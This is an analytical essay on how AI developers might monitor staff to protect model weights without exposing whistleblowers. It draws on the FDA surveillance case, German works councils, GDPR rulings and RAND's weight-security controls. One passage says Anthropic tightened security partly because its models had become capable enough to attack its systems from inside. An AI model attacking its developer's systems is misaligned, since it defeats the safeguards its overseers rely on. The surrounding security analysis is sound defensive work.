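Officials later disagreed about who had authorised the monitoring. Jeffrey Shuren, the center's director, testified that the chief information officer, Lori Davis, had authorised it. Davis testified that she took the center's request as the authorisation. Neither inquiry found a written authorisation, or any sign that officials had consulted a lawyer first. The contractors worked from a page of search terms written by the center's executive officer, Ruth McKee, which contained the word "Colonography", the format of the FDA's application numbers, and the names of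 employees whose reports Smith might have ghostwritten.

The program, Spector 360, took a screenshot every few seconds and recorded every keystroke, including passwords to private email and bank accounts. A second program, EnCase, copied the computers' disks and any private memory stick plugged into them. The contractors used EnCase to recover files that an employee had deleted from a private memory stick before connecting it to an FDA computer.

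Spector could not capture only relevant material, so the contractors reviewed tens of thousands of screenshots by hand. The collected material included messages to members of Congress and their staff, confidential submissions to the Office of Special Counsel, letters to the scientists' own lawyers, and draft complaints with editing notes in the margins. McKee testified, "I thought monitoring was fair game." She also said she gave her superiors only material about the disclosure of agency information, and none of the protected messages. The HHS Office of Inspector General found no evidence that anyone had opened the keystroke logs, used the passwords or set out to capture messages to Congress.

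In early June the contractors summarised what they had found in two weeks of screenshots. They sorted the people involved into groups and listed a member of Congress and congressional staff as "ancillary" subjects. The FDA had already begun to monitor a second scientist, Paul Hardy, and it added three more at the end of the month. Monitoring continued in some form until October 2011.

Four of the five scientists lost their posts, at least for a time, and the fifth stayed on. The FDA put Smith on leave in July 2010 and let his contract expire that month. Managers had tried to end the contract two years earlier, and Shuren described a "toxic" workplace, so the monitoring may not have been the only cause. The FDA did not renew a second scientist's appointment, and it gave a third scientist notice of removal but later rehired her temporarily. Hardy's service ended in October 2011, although House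 Oversight Committee and Senate Judiciary Committee staff reported that the only disclosures by him that officials had found were to Congress.

The monitoring never identified who had leaked to *The New York Times* or *The Wall Street Journal*. The center did conclude from it that an employee had made other unauthorised disclosures later, in the summer of 2010, and sent letters of apology to the companies affected. Software that records new activity is poorly suited to tracing an old leak. One contractor testified that his firm could have searched past email on the FDA's servers but hadn't. Another told the inspector general that such a search would generally miss anything sent through private webmail. In October 2009, after another leak, the center had used a method far less intrusive than recording the scientists' screens. It checked who had opened the file and found that Smith was the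 only person without a valid reason.

The FDA had collected the surveillance records to stop a leak. In May 2012 a printing contractor put about 80,000 pages of them on a public website, where they stayed for six days. The pages included confidential business documents and the scientists' letters to their lawyers.

### What the investigators concluded

In May 2010 the inspector general declined to investigate the leak that GE's lawyers had complained about, because it had no evidence of a crime. The Justice Department declined to prosecute that November. In its 2014 review, the HHS Office of Inspector General nevertheless found that the center's worry about leaks was reasonable, and noted that employees saw a notice at log-on saying they had no privacy on the network. The office criticised officials for not first consulting lawyers about whether such intrusive tools were appropriate and lawful.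 It did not rule on legality, because the scientists' lawsuit was still open.

The congressional staff, who worked for two Republicans, Representative Darrell Issa and Senator Charles Grassley, concluded that the surveillance was unlawful to the extent that it captured communications with Congress and the Office of Special Counsel. House Democrats defended the surveillance at a hearing and cited the inspector general's findings, according to the Associated Press' *Republicans blast FDA monitoring of whistleblowers* (2014). The two inquiries agree on most of the facts, but only the congressional staff took a position on whether the FDA broke the law.

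The Office of Special Counsel responded with general guidance in a memo by Special Counsel Carolyn Lerner, which VanRoekel and Bershteyn sent to agencies in June (*Office of Special Counsel Memorandum on Agency Monitoring Policies*, 2012). Lerner called monitoring designed to target disclosures to her office or to inspectors general "highly problematic". She wrote that an agency might be guilty of retaliation if it deliberately targeted such a submission, or even a draft of one, or if it monitored an employee's email simply because the employee had made a protected disclosure. The memo named no agency, but Nextgov noted in *OSC sends a stern warning about reading employees' emails* (2012) that the FDA was under investigation at the time. The office updated the memo in 2018.

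Lerner's test, like the rule in the executive order, depends on what the employer was trying to do. The FDA could have passed it. Its stated aim was to find the source of a leak, which the inspector general considered a reasonable concern. It captured the protected messages because the software captured everything. Purpose limitation alone would probably not have protected the scientists, who also needed a limit on how much the FDA could collect for a legitimate purpose.

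The FDA's interim policy of September 2013 went some way towards this. Only three of the agency's most senior officials could authorise monitoring, and they had to consult lawyers, record the reason and the facts behind it, and keep the monitoring narrow. The inspector general was satisfied, but the House Oversight Committee and Senate Judiciary Committee staff were not, since officials could still read protected messages. The staff wanted the FDA to filter out such messages so that nobody would keep or share them, and argued that approval by senior officials is not enough. The case supports them on that point, because Shuren, who approved the monitoring, ran the center whose managers the scientists had accused.

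### A specimen rule for an AI developer

The US Constitution's Fourth Amendment limits how a government may search its employees' computers, but it doesn't bind private companies. A developer would have to write similar limits into its own contracts, or a legislature would have to impose them. The sample below applies the lessons of the FDA case and the federal rules to a company, with illustrative time periods. The independent reviewer is someone the executives under scrutiny cannot direct or remove. The access log records who searched monitoring data, when they searched it, and what reason they gave.

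1. Permitted uses. Security staff may search records about a named employee only to investigate suspected theft, sabotage, unauthorised access or a threat of violence, or to obey a court or regulator. They first write down the suspected act, the facts behind the suspicion, and the records and dates they need.
2. Forbidden uses. Nobody may search monitoring data to identify the author of a complaint, to learn who has contacted a lawyer, regulator, legislator, director or journalist, or to look for breaches by people because they have criticised the company. A complaint never raises an employee's risk score.
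3. Protected messages. The company filters out messages to lawyers, regulators, legislators and the internal reporting channel as far as it can. An analyst who opens one anyway stops reading, seals it and tells the reviewer.
4. Known critics. Security staff may suspend anyone's access for three working days without permission. A longer suspension, or any search of a named person's messages or screen recordings, needs the reviewer's approval. The reviewer checks whether the person has complained, and about whom. Nobody whom the complaint accuses may request the search, approve it or see the results.
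5. Mixed leaks. If a leaked document contains both trade secrets and evidence against the company, the reviewer runs the inquiry. The reviewer gives the company a name only if the leak exposed secrets that the criticism did not need.
6. Discipline. Human resources receives only the evidence about the act named in the request, and checks how the company treated other people who did the same.
7. Retention. The company deletes screen recordings and copies of messages after 90 days and other logs after a year, unless an open case or complaint needs them. It keeps the access log for five years.
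8. Breach. The company may not discipline an employee on the basis of evidence from a forbidden search. It may use that evidence to stop a theft or report a serious crime. The reviewer tells the employee about the search, and the employee can sue for reinstatement or damages under the contract.

Under the fourth clause, the reviewer handles every employee's case, because security staff could otherwise identify critics by seeing whose cases went to the reviewer. The reviewer can't look up critics who complained anonymously, so those critics depend on the second clause and on analysts recognising forbidden requests.

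The fifth clause is for cases like the FDA's. A reviewer who received GE's letter could have searched the FDA's mail servers for GE's data and checked who had opened the application, without recording anyone's screen. The reviewer might never have found the source, but the FDA didn't find it either.

Companies would probably resist the eighth clause most, because it could oblige a developer to keep paying an engineer who had sold source code if a vindictive director had ordered the search that exposed him. The company could still bar him from its systems and call the police. Without the clause, however, a director who orders a forbidden search risks little, since the search will often find some breach that seems to justify it. The clause applies only to searches for a forbidden purpose, so a clerical error, such as a wrong date on a form, would not trigger it.

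The third clause is the weakest. Software can exclude a message addressed to a regulator, but a screenshot may show a draft with no address, and someone has to look at it to find out what it is. Other people had already seen the scientists' letters by the time McKee withheld them from her superiors. A developer that recorded the screens of staff who handle its weights would have the same problem. It could have a separate team review the screenshots first, or stop recording screens. The whole rule also assumes that access controls bind the people in charge and that those people cannot remove the reviewer. President Trump, for example, removed more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025.

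### A critic who copies files

Suppose the engineer with the 300 gigabytes of test transcripts picks out 40 that contradict her director's report, puts them on a private drive and gives the drive to California's attorney general. The law may protect her disclosure, but she has also taken confidential files out of the company.

The company can argue that the engineer's copying is a breach whatever her motive. A thief's log would look the same, and if a good motive excused copying, a thief could protect himself by filing a complaint first. Transcripts of safety tests may contain instructions for hacking or for making weapons, and a private drive is easy to lose. The attorney general can demand documents from the company, so the engineer needed only to say which ones to ask for.

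She can reply that, without the transcripts, it would be her word against the director's. The company could suspend her access as soon as anyone suspected her, and she would never see the files again. The people she accuses may be able to alter or delete them. An official who has never seen the transcripts would not know what to request or whether the company had handed over all of them.

Whether the law protects a federal employee's disclosure can depend on who receives it. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers disclosures to the press as well as to officials, but not disclosures that another law specifically prohibits. The HHS Office of Inspector General notes that one statute makes it a crime for FDA staff to reveal manufacturers' trade secrets, with an exception for Congress but not for the media. The guide from the National Counterintelligence and Security Center contrasts lawful whistleblowing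 with unlawful leaking, and an analyst could easily conclude from this that any contact with a journalist is a leak.

The engineer works for a private company, so she would look to other laws. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects people from liability under trade-secret law if they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. It would not help her if the director's conduct was dangerous but legal. It also does not clearly prevent the company from firing her for breaking its rules on copying.

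Under the specimen rule, the company could suspend her access at once and take back the laptop, but it could not read her letter to the attorney general. The reviewer would keep a sealed copy of the transcripts, so neither side could destroy the evidence, and would advise on discipline according to how much she took and whom she gave it to. Giving forty relevant transcripts to a public official would justify a warning at most. Handing over all 300 gigabytes would be harder to defend, and copying the weights harder still, since she wouldn't need them to report a misleading safety test.

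The company could also let employees ask the reviewer to preserve files before they make a complaint. An engineer with that option would have less excuse for keeping a private copy, provided she had good reason to trust the reviewer.

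## The case for giving staff and regulators a say over monitoring

Supporters of outside consent think rules that management writes and enforces cannot protect employees from management, because whoever applies them usually reports to the leaders a critic might accuse. They want the monitoring to be approved beforehand or reviewed afterwards by a body that management does not appoint. Some would rely on independent directors or auditors, but the best-developed models are Europe's data protection regulators and its works councils, which employees elect. Legislators did not design either for AI developers, so most of the evidence about them comes from warehouses, shops and ordinary offices.

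### How a German works council agrees to monitoring

In Germany, employees at any site with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council to represent them to their employer. The German Federal Ministry of Justice's *Works Constitution Act* (2001) provides for a secret ballot every four years. A site with 150 voters elects seven members, and one with 1,200 elects fifteen. The act does not cover executives. Anyone who obstructs the council or penalises its members for their council work can be imprisoned for up to a year.

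Section 87 lists the matters on which an employer needs the council's agreement, including "technical devices designed to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". According to Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer?*, Germany's Federal Labour Court has read "designed" to mean merely suitable. Ius Laboris, an alliance of employment law firms, estimates that about 80 per cent of IT applications can reveal something about their users' performance or behaviour. A developer would therefore need agreement for its badge readers, chat system and code repository, as well as for software it bought to detect spies.

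Other sections of the act would also apply to an insider-threat program. Section 94 requires the council's approval for staff questionnaires, which would cover the disclosure form in the draft SL5 standard. It also requires approval for general criteria for assessing employees, which might cover risk scores. Under section 102, a dismissal is void unless the employer has first consulted the council and given its reasons. The council's objection does not by itself stop the dismissal, but its members may know how the company treated others who broke the same rule, which makes selective enforcement harder to hide.

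The company and the council record their decisions in a works agreement, which both sign and the company displays on the premises. The agreement binds the employer directly, and an employee cannot waive rights under it without the council's consent. The employer therefore cannot avoid its limits by having recruits sign a broader consent to monitoring.

The act leaves the contents of an agreement to the two sides. IG Metall Baden-Württemberg, a regional branch of the metalworkers' union, wants councils to rule out the monitoring of performance and behaviour from the start. No insider-threat program could work under a complete ban, because it has to look for unusual behaviour. A developer and its council could instead agree on a list of the systems that hold monitoring data, the fields each one records and the functions the company has switched off. They could add limits on searches and retention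 like those in the specimen rule, and let council members inspect the access log at fixed intervals. Management could not change these terms alone. Either side can normally end an agreement with three months' notice, but on matters such as monitoring the old terms stay in force until a new agreement replaces them.

The council's power is mainly defensive. Noerr explains that the council has a say in the form of a system the employer decides to introduce. It could not force a company to install an access log, but it could reject a monitoring tool that lacked one.

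If the two sides cannot agree, either may take the matter to a conciliation committee. Each side appoints the same number of members, and together they choose an independent chair, or the labour court appoints one if they can't agree. Suppose the dispute is about recording the screens of 40 people who handle model weights, and each side has three members. The six members vote first without the chair. If they split three to three, they resume the discussion and vote again with the chair, who can break the tie. The committee must weigh the interests of the business and the employees, and its decision takes the place of an agreement between the two sides. Either side has two weeks to ask the labour court to overturn the decision for exceeding the committee's powers.

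The works council can therefore delay monitoring but cannot veto it permanently. The employer cannot act until the council agrees or the committee decides, according to Business Location Center's *German Works Council Constitution Act*, which is written for prospective investors.

### Reading employees' messages

Courts can also check employers' monitoring under human rights law. A Romanian company asked an employee, Bogdan Bărbulescu, to set up a Yahoo Messenger account to answer customers' questions. It monitored his communications on the account and dismissed him for breaking a ban on personal use of its computers, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Bărbulescu v. Romania [GC]* (2017). In September 2017 the court's Grand Chamber held that the Romanian courts had failed to protect his right to respect for his private life and correspondence.

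The European Convention on Human Rights binds states, so an employee must rely on national courts to apply it to a private employer. Ropes & Gray's *The European Court of Human Rights sets out criteria for lawful monitoring* (2017) reproduces the factors those courts should consider. The table applies these factors to a developer that reads staff messages to look for theft of its model weights.

| Factor | What would help the developer | What would count against it |
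|---|---|---|
| Notice | It told staff beforehand that analysts may read the content of messages | The handbook mentions only "security monitoring" |
| Extent of the intrusion | Two analysts read one engineer's messages from a two-week period | Software reads everyone's messages indefinitely |
| Reasons | A log shows that the engineer copied part of a model | Executives have a general worry about spies |
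| Less intrusive methods | Analysts checked file transfers first and could not settle the question | Analysts started with the messages |
| Consequences for the employee | The company uses the messages only to decide whether she took the weights | The company dismisses her for mocking the chief executive |
| Safeguards | Someone outside the security team must approve access to the content | Any director can ask an analyst for the messages |

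An AI developer would have stronger reasons for monitoring than most employers because of the harm a stolen model could do. It would have more trouble showing that less intrusive methods would not be enough. Two terabytes of weights are too large to send through a chat window, so the evidence of copying is mostly in the transfer logs. Messages may show that an employee is talking to a buyer, but that hardly justifies reading everyone's messages all the time.

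The factor on consequences is close to purpose limitation, because a court asks whether the employer used the results for its declared aim. A company that monitored staff to find thieves and then used the results to punish a critic would do badly on this factor. CGLJ's *ECtHR* notes that the court also expects employees to have access to a remedy.

Still, courts weigh these considerations together, so a company can fail on one and win overall. Inside Privacy's *New Ruling in European Employee Monitoring Case* points out that national courts keep some discretion over who wins, provided they weigh both sides' interests properly. The remedy can also be slow. Bărbulescu applied to the court in 2008, nine years before the judgment.

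### Impact assessments and the Amazon case

European data protection law also makes employers justify risky monitoring before it begins. Under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before handling personal data in a way likely to create a high risk to people's rights. The assessment covers the data, the purpose, why the processing is necessary and proportionate, the risks, and the measures to reduce them. If a high risk would remain despite those measures, the organisation must consult the regulator before starting.

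A developer that prepared the assessment honestly would list the exposure of internal critics among the risks. But the company prepares the assessment itself, and an executive who hoped to trace critics would not write that down. The document is more useful after something has gone wrong, when a regulator can compare the company's stated plans with the searches it ran.

Skipping the assessment can itself be a breach. France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, fined a real estate company €40,000 for several breaches, including the lack of an assessment for its monitoring software, and took account of the company's small size, according to Lewis Silkin's *Property watch real estate company fined for excessive surveillance* (2025). The software took screenshots at intervals that managers chose for each employee. The company also continuously recorded sound and video of its staff, to prevent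 theft, it said, and supervisors could watch live on a phone app (Arthur Cox's *Employee Monitoring at Work*).

Regulators can do more than impose fines. *Société Amazon Europe Core* (Conseil d'État, 2022) records that the CNIL gave an Amazon company three months to change its use of website cookies, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay, and ordered its decision published. The GDPR also lets regulators ban a use of data or order the data deleted. For a rich AI developer, an order to switch off part of its insider-threat program would probably matter more than a fine.

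The CNIL's case against Amazon France Logistique, which runs Amazon's large French warehouses, shows how closely a regulator can examine a monitoring system. The CNIL investigated after press reports and also received complaints from employees. Workers carried scanners that recorded each task, and Amazon used the data to calculate measures of their quality, productivity and inactivity. In December 2023 the CNIL fined the company €32 million. Its account of the decision, CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024), objects to three of the measures:

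- an alert when a worker stored an item less than 1.25 seconds after scanning the previous one;
- a record of scanner inactivity lasting ten minutes or more;
- a record of interruptions lasting between one and ten minutes.

The CNIL also objected to Amazon keeping all the data and the resulting statistics on each worker for 31 days. It thought live data and weekly summaries were enough for supervisors.

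On 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that all three measures were lawful but that the 31-day retention was not. It cut the fine to €15 million, according to ACA-Europe's *Aperçu des mois de décembre 2025 et janvier 2026* (2026). The court considered the measures less intrusive than the CNIL had. It found, for example, that the record of shorter interruptions covered only the periods just before and after scheduled breaks. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports that the court rejected the retention period because Amazon could not show why it needed to keep the data from each measure for the full 31 days.

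The ruling does not limit an AI developer to 31 days of logs. Amazon kept its data to manage and train workers, whereas an investigator may need older records to trace a spy. But the developer would have to justify how long it keeps each kind of record, and it would probably not be enough to say that the records might be useful one day.

Amazon did not contest another finding, about the security of its video surveillance. Several people shared one account with a weak password, which made it harder to establish who had viewed the footage. A shared account would also make it harder for a critic to confirm a suspicion that a director had looked through footage.

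The Amazon case concerned productivity, so it is limited evidence of how a regulator would handle a search for a dissenter. The case also took six years from the first inspections to the final ruling.

### What the EU AI Act will add

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance and behaviour as high-risk. Software that scores employees for insider risk would very likely qualify. Employers that use it will have to assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs for at least six months. They will also have to inform the works council before putting it into use, according to Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026). The act does not require the council's consent, so it adds little for German staff, who already have a stronger right under section 87.

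These rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, and the delay covers AI used in employment, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms. Private companies' systems already in service by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. A developer that installed its software earlier in 2027 could avoid the duties for years. Whether regular retraining counts as a significant change may become an important dispute.

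Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned AI that infers employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. A developer therefore may not use AI to analyse faces or voices on video calls to find disgruntled staff. The ban probably does not cover software that looks for anger in written messages, because the act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions from biometric data.

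### Which developers' staff have these rights

OpenAI and Anthropic both announced offices in Munich in 2025, and their employees there can elect a works council. So can staff at German developers such as Black Forest Labs, which makes image models. A council forms only if employees elect one, and three employees can call the meeting that starts an election. Developers seldom disclose whether their staff have elected a council.

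Staff rights vary elsewhere in Europe. In France, home of the developer Mistral, an employer must consult an elected staff committee before introducing monitoring, but the committee cannot block the monitoring. Austria requires a works agreement for monitoring that affects human dignity, according to Eurofound's *Austria* (2023). Google DeepMind's staff in London can rely on the European Convention and on British data protection law, which also requires impact assessments, but they have no equivalent of section 87.

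Most employees of the leading American developers work in the United States, where no comparable body has to approve monitoring. The GDPR doesn't normally protect an engineer in San Francisco who works for an American company. California's privacy regulations, in force since January 2026, require some businesses to assess the risks of automated profiling of their workers but don't give the workers a vote.

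American employees can form a union and bargain over monitoring, though few engineers at AI developers have one. A company that voluntarily created a works council could break the National Labor Relations Act, which aims to prevent sham unions by forbidding employers to dominate or fund organisations that represent employees in dealings over working conditions. A developer would need to design any elected monitoring committee carefully to comply with the Act, or let its staff organise one.

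### Security objections and replies

A security team would worry first about who sits on the council. The draft SL5 standard calls for close vetting of people with sensitive access, but council members are elected, and the company cannot remove one because of debts or foreign ties. A foreign intelligence service could recruit a member or encourage an agent to stand for election.

German law requires council members and the experts they consult to maintain confidentiality. Anyone who reveals a business secret that the employer has declared confidential risks up to a year in prison, or two years if they did it for gain. That should discourage gossip, but it adds little deterrent for a spy, who already risks prison for stealing a model. More importantly, the council can negotiate over kinds of records and rules for searching them without seeing files on suspects. If it wanted to check individual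 cases, it could choose two members willing to undergo vetting to read the files on the company's premises. Disputes would remain, because the act entitles the council to any documentation it needs for its duties, and a council might reasonably want to know what triggers an alert.

Employers also complain of delay. Luther's *Dauerbrenner Software vs. Mitbestimmung*, written from the employer's side, says that the courts interpret section 87 too rigidly and that some councils are obstructive and exercise their rights for their own sake. The conciliation committee must act "without delay" but has no fixed deadline, and a developer that discovers an intrusion cannot wait weeks for permission to install a detection tool.

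A standing agreement could solve much of this by approving classes of tools in advance and including an emergency procedure. Section 87 has no emergency clause, but other parts of the act offer precedents. An employer may make an urgent transfer before the council responds, but must go to the labour court within three days if the council disputes the urgency. A ship's captain may make temporary arrangements to keep the vessel running. A developer's agreement could let security staff activate a tool at once, provided they tell two council members within a day and switch it off after ten days unless the council or the conciliation committee has approved it.

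Executives could abuse such a procedure by declaring an emergency on the day a critical memo leaked. The agreement would have to restrict the emergency data to cases of suspected theft or sabotage, and require the company to seal the data if it did not get approval.

The remaining security objection is that consultation warns the spy. But a developer could probably justify a short covert operation if it documented its reasons first. La Samaritaine, a Paris department store, hid cameras in its storerooms after thefts, and employees found them within weeks. In *Hidden cameras*, the regulator CNIL faulted the store for failing to analyse beforehand whether the cameras complied with the law, record that they were temporary, or tell its data protection officer. It did not object to the secrecy alone. A spy would also gain little from learning that the company logs file transfers, which he would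 assume anyway. Knowing the exact volume that triggers an alert would help him more, but the works agreement could leave that out.

Supporters find it harder to answer the objection that a council may not want to protect a critic. A researcher who urges the company to stop training new models threatens the value of colleagues' shares, and those colleagues elect the council. The German act also requires the council to cooperate with the employer for the good of both the employees and the business. Some councils may also lack the technical knowledge to use their powers. Eurofound's *Works councils oppose electronic surveillance*, an undated and fairly old report, found that Austrian councils often made limited use of their rights over staff data for this reason. German law now partly addresses this problem by treating outside expertise as necessary whenever a council has to assess AI.

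A regulator has no financial stake in the company, but it has to learn of a problem before it can act. In the Amazon case, it relied on press reports and employees' complaints. Staff are less likely to talk to reporters or complain if they fear that their employer will trace them.

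## The case for guarding the weights and collecting less about staff

Purpose limits, works councils and regulators govern records a company already holds. Supporters of a fourth view want the company to hold fewer of them. If a developer makes its weights very hard to copy, they argue, it has less need to know about its employees' debts, moods and messages, and a director who wants to identify a critic will find little to search. The company would still log all activity involving the weights, but it would do without most other records, such as screenshots, keystrokes, message archives and questionnaires about private life.

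The technical side of this view comes mostly from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which defined the five security levels after interviews with 32 experts. RAND itself doesn't hold the view, because from level 3 upwards it also recommends an insider-threat program, with background checks on all employees and extensive screening every six months for those who can access the weights or other sensitive systems. Supporters borrow RAND's controls for protecting the weights and argue that a developer that applied them strictly could run a much smaller insider-threat program.

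### Controls that leave less to watch

At level 3, RAND would let at most 100 people run their own code on the weights through an interface that restricts output, at most 50 work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 make copies. Even if these groups did not overlap, only 170 people would have such access. At a company of 4,000, the other 3,830 could use the model but not copy it, so the company would have little reason to look for weight thieves among them. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about the numbers. Some insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

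RAND also recommends that at least two people approve any change to sensitive code, and that several people, including a senior executive, approve each full copy of the weights. A spy then needs an accomplice or a careless colleague. If one employee in 200 would help a thief, the chance that two randomly chosen employees would both help is about 1 in 40,000. The real risk is higher, because colleagues approve each other's requests without reading them and an attacker can take over two laptops instead of recruiting two people. At level 4, RAND therefore suggests a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the code that handles the weights takes effect, so that somebody else has time to notice it. These checks, like the two-person rule in the SL5 draft, don't require the developer to keep files on the approvers.

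An isolated enclave is a room or network without outside connections, where researchers can run any code. Guards search bags at the door to keep phones and storage devices from going in or out, so the company can avoid monitoring staff messages. RAND considers this promising for the most flexible research but expensive and hard to scale, and expects that detecting electronics that people carry may become harder.

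Ordinary encryption does not stop a server's administrator from reading the weights in memory while the model runs. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The chip generates a key that never leaves a sealed area. That area runs only code that reviewers have audited and signed, and the code decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs only the answer. An administrator with full control of the server would see only encrypted data. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step. In mid-2024, however, the versions for AI chips were not ready for production and did not protect against physical attacks.

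### Copying one terabyte under a cap

Limits on outgoing data work because a model is enormous and most of the results a researcher needs are small. RAND gives the example of a server that accepts any code from authorised users but returns only 400 kilobytes an hour. One terabyte is 10¹² bytes, so a thief who used the whole allowance day and night would need

10¹² ÷ 400,000 = 2,500,000 hours, or about 285 years.

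The thief may not need the whole file. RAND warns that a version with only four bits per weight can still perform well, and that a quarter of some models might be dangerous on its own. It advises developers to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth the size of the file. The second column of times is based on that assumption.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy 1 terabyte | Time to copy 100 gigabytes |
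|---|---|---|
| None, on a connection of one gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 29 years |
| 1 gigabyte a month, one researcher | 83 years | 8 years |
| 1 gigabyte a month each, 50 researchers together | 20 months | 2 months |

RAND's more flexible alternative is the monthly quota, with a maximum of, for example, 50 accounts. A spy using one account would still be copying long after the model was obsolete, but an attacker who had taken over all 50 could finish in two months. RAND also suggests limiting the server's total output to less than 1 per cent of the weights a year. For this file that is 10 gigabytes, less than the 12 gigabytes a year that a single researcher's quota allows, so a developer with a model of this size would have to set the quotas much lower.

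Customers make the limits harder to apply. A data centre that returns a billion words a day to users sends out roughly six gigabytes of text. At level 4, RAND suggests limiting the data that leaves in a year, across all connections, to about 5 per cent of the size of the weights. For a one-terabyte model, the data centre would reach that limit in just over a week. RAND's longer-term answer is a sealed device that can run and fine-tune a model but cannot output its weights. In 2024, RAND knew of nobody who had built one. Some of the experts called output limits in general an incredibly useful tool that hardly affects legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and harmed that work.

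### What is in place in 2026

In May 2025 Anthropic announced that two people had to authorise access to its weights and that it had put "preliminary" limits on data leaving the systems that hold them. It expected eventually to set the limits low enough that a thief who had broken deep into its systems would still struggle to finish copying the weights before being noticed. The company listed defences against more sophisticated insiders among the things it still had to improve.

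Fifteen months later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that fewer people and automated accounts had standing access to systems containing weights or customer data. Its computing clusters now block all outbound traffic by default. The post doesn't give the number of accounts or the bandwidth, so an outsider can't repeat the calculation above for Anthropic's models.

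Anthropic made these changes partly because its models had become capable enough to attack its systems from inside. This strengthens the case for guarding the weights, because a blocked connection stops AI agents and foreign hackers as well as dishonest employees, whereas a file on an engineer's debts helps only against that engineer.

A 2026 commentary, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts the leading companies at roughly RAND's level 3, which is meant to stop criminal gangs and ordinary insiders but not capable states. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a developer's weights are no more secure than the cloud companies that host them. Monitoring its own staff tells a developer little about a technician at the cloud company. Confidential computing could protect the weights from that technician too, once it can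 resist physical attacks.

### Files on staff as a target

In 2015 the US government disclosed that intruders had stolen its records of background investigations for security clearances. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024), a former member of Anthropic's security team, attributes the theft to Chinese state actors and says they took 22 million records and many fingerprints. Clearance investigations use a form called the SF-86, which Ladish says covers debts, gambling, romantic relationships and foreign contacts, "basically all the things that you'd need in order to blackmail someone".

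According to Ladish, the theft exposed some CIA officers even though the agency kept its files in a different database. Chinese intelligence could look for supposed diplomats who should have had a clearance but were missing from the stolen records, and the United States had to withdraw officers from several countries. Ladish's account is second-hand and is weaker evidence than the theft itself.

A developer that used its own version of the form, as the SL5 draft proposes, would also create a list of employees open to blackmail, which anyone who broke in could use. The controls on weights would protect such a list poorly because it is small. At 400 kilobytes an hour, a one-megabyte file on one employee takes two and a half hours to copy. Analysts also need to read the files, so the company can't seal them inside a chip. The files could also leak by accident, as the Food and Drug Administration's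 surveillance records did through a printing contractor's mistake.

People who favour vetting can answer that a company need not keep all the information it collects. An investigator could check an applicant's finances, record only that she passed, and delete the details. That would remove much of the danger, but at the next screening investigators would lack the old answers they would want to compare with the new ones.

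### Whether surveillance reduces misconduct

Supporters also doubt that watching people closely makes them behave better. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, where the *Common Sense Guide* was written, use the term "positive deterrence" for giving employees reasons to act in the employer's interest, such as fair treatment and help with problems at work. In an exploratory 2016 study there, *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, Andrew Moore and colleagues examined a handful of insider cases and surveyed organisations about their working conditions and insider incidents. Organisations that gave their staff more support tended to report less misconduct.

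The sample was small, and a survey of this kind cannot establish causation. Managers may find it easier to be generous where employees give little trouble. The researchers recommended positive deterrence as a complement to monitoring, so the study doesn't support replacing one with the other.

*Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence on monitoring, from two studies. The researchers first surveyed more than 100 employees and found that those who were monitored broke more rules. As Advisory Board's *Why intensive employee monitoring can actually backfire* (2022) notes, that result is only a correlation, and employers may monitor most where employees already misbehave. The researchers then gave 200 people tasks, told half that they were under surveillance, and gave everyone a chance to cheat. Those who believed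 they were being watched cheated more.

The full paper is *Stripped of agency* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2023), in the *Journal of Management*. Its explanation is that people under surveillance feel less responsible for their own conduct, as if the person watching had taken over that responsibility. Fair treatment weakens the effect. *Surveilling Employees Erodes Trust* (Thiel, McClean and colleagues, 2024) reports two later studies in which performance fell and rule-breaking rose when supervisors used monitoring to control people, as an insider-threat program does, rather than to help them improve.

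These findings are weak evidence about model theft. Thiel told Brink News that the misconduct in this research ranges from sabotage and theft down to lateness and slacking. Participants who cheat on a short task risk almost nothing, unlike an engineer who sells a model and could go to prison. The researchers accept that monitoring can deter some theft.

Other experiments had mixed results. For *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins and checked some of the students' work for mistakes. Monitoring improved the work only when the penalties were harsh, and it made the students less punctual. About 10 per cent of participants stole, and monitoring did not affect this. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Rational Cheaters vs. Intrinsic Motivators* describes a telephone fundraising company that paid bonuses for pledges and deducted pledges it could not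 confirm. The company secretly made its checks look weaker than they were. Cheating rose overall, although a substantial number of callers stayed honest.

Together, the experiments suggest that a developer would see some resentment and petty rule-breaking under heavy surveillance, and some opportunism if it dropped all checks. Neither policy is likely to change a foreign agent's behavior much. The evidence for lighter monitoring is therefore stronger for the general workforce than for the few people who can copy the weights.

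### What guarding the weights leaves exposed

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's levels to the techniques and know-how behind AI systems. Better algorithms are very valuable. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, they halved the computing a language model needed to reach a given performance. Limits on bandwidth can't stop such a technique from leaking, because it is much smaller than a model and a researcher can remember it or mention it in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore recommend that, from level 3, developers use software to look for unusual employee behaviour. At level 4 they add rules on travel, relationships and social media.

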